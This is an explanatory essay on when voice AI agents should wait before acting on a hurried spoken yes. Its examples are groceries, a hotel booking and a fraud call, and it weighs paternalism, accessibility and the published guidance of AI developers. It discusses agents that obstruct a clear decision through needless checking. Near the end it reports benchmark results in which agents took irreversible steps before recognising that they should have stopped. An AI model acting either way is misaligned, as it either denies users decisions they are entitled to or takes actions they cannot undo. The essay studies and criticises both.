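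Urgency can also be a reason for suspicion. In a common fraud, a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble who needs money immediately. If the victim tells the agent to send 5,000 dollars, the yes may be clear and the delay may seem unbearable, but the money will be very hard to get back. Whether it is safe to wait depends on whether the emergency is real, so the agent should suggest ringing the relative on a known number before it sends anything.

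When an offer is about to expire, waiting can mean losing it. Here the shop is holding the delivery slot until six. At twenty past five, the agent can safely wait for the cook to put the pot down, but by one minute to six, waiting means giving up the slot. With the invented numbers, the agent should still wait unless the harm to the cook of losing the slot exceeds 2.75, more than three times the figure assumed earlier. Most people can wait until tomorrow for their groceries. Someone with an empty fridge and no way to reach a shop might value today's slot that highly, in which case a short question at the last minute is better than none.

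Shops set the deadlines on their offers, and they would have a reason to shorten them if agents always pressed for an answer before an offer expired. Many offers will still be available the next day, so an agent working for the cook should check for this before treating the deadline as a reason not to wait.

In the third case, a driver wants a hotel room for tonight. The agent has found one for 240 dollars with no refund, and suggests deciding at the next stop. "No, book it," the driver says. "240, no refund, I know." The agent should book the room, because the driver has repeated the two facts that matter without being asked, which is better evidence of understanding than most people give when they click a button at a desk.

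If the driver had said only "yeah, yeah, just do it", the agent could reply, "You can't get a refund on this one. Book it?" That takes about three seconds. If the driver says yes again, the agent should accept it, because the driver has heard the main risk and chosen not to know the rest. Dougherty's account of consent allows that choice.

Even if a driver insists on going ahead, the agent can reasonably stay quiet until the car is through a junction, because a distracted driver can hurt people in other cars who haven't agreed to the risk. The agent should also avoid arguing about whether to wait, since an argument is as distracting as making a booking.

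### Is it disrespectful to wait?

Many people would resent an agent that heard "yes" and did nothing. Their complaint is that the agent is being *paternalistic*, meaning that it interferes with their choice for their own good. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The cook is a competent adult.
2. The cook said yes to the membership.
3. If a competent adult says yes to something that mainly affects themselves, others should respect that choice.
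4. An agent that holds back after a yes overrides the choice.
5. So an agent that holds back treats the cook with disrespect.

The first premise is true, since someone draining pasta still has the capacity to decide. The third is close to what AI developers tell their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and to care about their wellbeing "without being paternalistic". For example, if Claude disagrees with how a user wants software fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

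The second premise is weaker. A cook who heard only "84 dollars" and "OK?" agreed only to the groceries, so respecting their choice doesn't require the agent to start a membership.

The fourth premise is mistaken because checking whether a person made a choice is different from overriding it. When a waiter repeats an order back to a noisy table, the customers still decide what they eat. Likewise, an agent that asks about the membership again after dinner leaves the decision with the cook, as long as it starts the membership if the cook says "join". It should do so even if the membership looks like poor value, because the cook is entitled to make a bad bargain that they understand.

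This reply works only if the agent will accept a clear yes. If the driver has repeated the price and the refund terms and the agent still insists on discussing it at the next stop, the agent is obstructing the driver's decision rather than confirming it.

The reply also fails when a delay decides the matter. If the agent keeps checking until one minute past six, the cook loses the slot whether or not they wanted it. Even if the agent is right that a lost slot is better than an unwanted subscription, it is weighing the cook's interests for them. Some paternalism of that kind may be justified when a mistake would be expensive, but it is not a neutral check.

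The check also delays people who understood the question the first time. If seven cooks in ten give the right answer at the stove, and between nine and ten would give it after dinner, the agent makes all ten wait to save two or three from a mistake. The seven who were right at the stove may reasonably feel that the agent doesn't trust them. This is a good reason to check only decisions where a mistake would be serious, and to let people set in advance how much checking they want.

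Checks can be unfair in less visible ways too. A shop could program its agent to ask "are you sure?" whenever customers cancel a membership and never when they join. Each question would be harmless, but together they would steer people towards paying. An agent that guesses from people's voices whether they are confused may also question those with slurred speech or an unfamiliar accent more often. It would then treat some competent adults as less able to make up their minds, which is what the objection is about.

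### When a screen is no help

Sending the terms to a phone lets the cook read them after dinner, but it may be much less useful for a blind person. Many blind people use a *screen reader*, software that speaks the text on a phone or computer screen or sends it to a braille display. If the summary arrives as a picture of a receipt, or in an app with unlabelled buttons, the screen reader may have nothing to read. Telling the person to look at the screen later then amounts to a refusal, and a rule that sent every costly decision to a screen would let sighted people buy things that blind people couldn't. People who read with difficulty, or who can't use a touchscreen, could have the same problem.

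Properly labelled text removes much of the difficulty because a person using a screen reader can move through the terms line by line, repeat a sentence or change the speed. Voice agents could offer similar control. After dinner, the agent might say, "You can say 'price', 'dates' or 'cancelling' to hear that part again." A decision made this way should count without the person having to confirm it on a screen afterwards.

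Designers should also avoid treating the use of speech as a sign of distraction. A blind person with nothing else to do may answer in half a second because they are a practised listener. In their survey of smart glasses, Zhang and colleagues argue that the same function needs different thresholds in different settings, including accessibility and everyday assistance. The threshold for waiting should depend on what the person is doing and how serious a mistake would be, not on whether they can see.

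### What developers tell their models

The companies that make these models publish some guidance on when to pause. It deals with irreversible actions more directly than with distracted people.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and they count excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm. They ask Claude to avoid stopping unnecessarily during long autonomous tasks, for instance by making its choices easy to reverse. But they also ask it to take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The cost threshold expresses the same reasoning algebraically.

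The constitution also lists what Claude should consider when it helps someone, including their immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, but the list doesn't mention whether the person is listening. The closest example is a user who says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, where Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. A hurried cook's stress could also fall under wellbeing, but the example is about caring for a stressed person and doesn't address whether their yes is reliable.

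OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. A new version, published on 29 October 2026, is built around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

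The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to distinguishing between checking a choice and overriding it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the person reflect, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. By the same principle, an agent shouldn't refuse to start the membership merely because it predicts that the cook will regret joining, or start it because it predicts that the cook will be pleased.

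According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the Spec tells models to state their assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In the Spec's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is sensible because the user's standing permission did not anticipate a new account, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. By voice, though, stating an assumption is a much weaker safeguard than asking. If the agent says "I'll start the membership" while the tap is running, the cook may never know that it assumed anything.

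Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's rule about controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. A hurried cook who snaps "stop checking and just do it" might therefore switch off a safeguard. The Spec partly addresses this. Under it, Cornelißen notes, the model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. On that reading, the cook's instruction would apply only to tonight's groceries.

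Neither the email example nor the bank example involves speech or divided attention. The guidance treats asking as the careful choice and assumes the person will then consider the question. That is reasonable for someone reading a message at a desk, but less so for the cook. In the cook's case, the same assumption made the cost threshold look safer than it was.

Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will stop when it should. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Latif and colleagues cite AgentAbstain, a test that gives text agents pairs of nearly identical tasks, only one of which they should carry out. An agent that always acted, or never did, could score at most 50 per cent. The best of 17 leading models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and some agents took an irreversible step before recognising that they should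 have stopped. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting when they should than at holding back when they should. The tasks were typed, so the test doesn't show how well an agent would recognise that a spoken yes had come too quickly.
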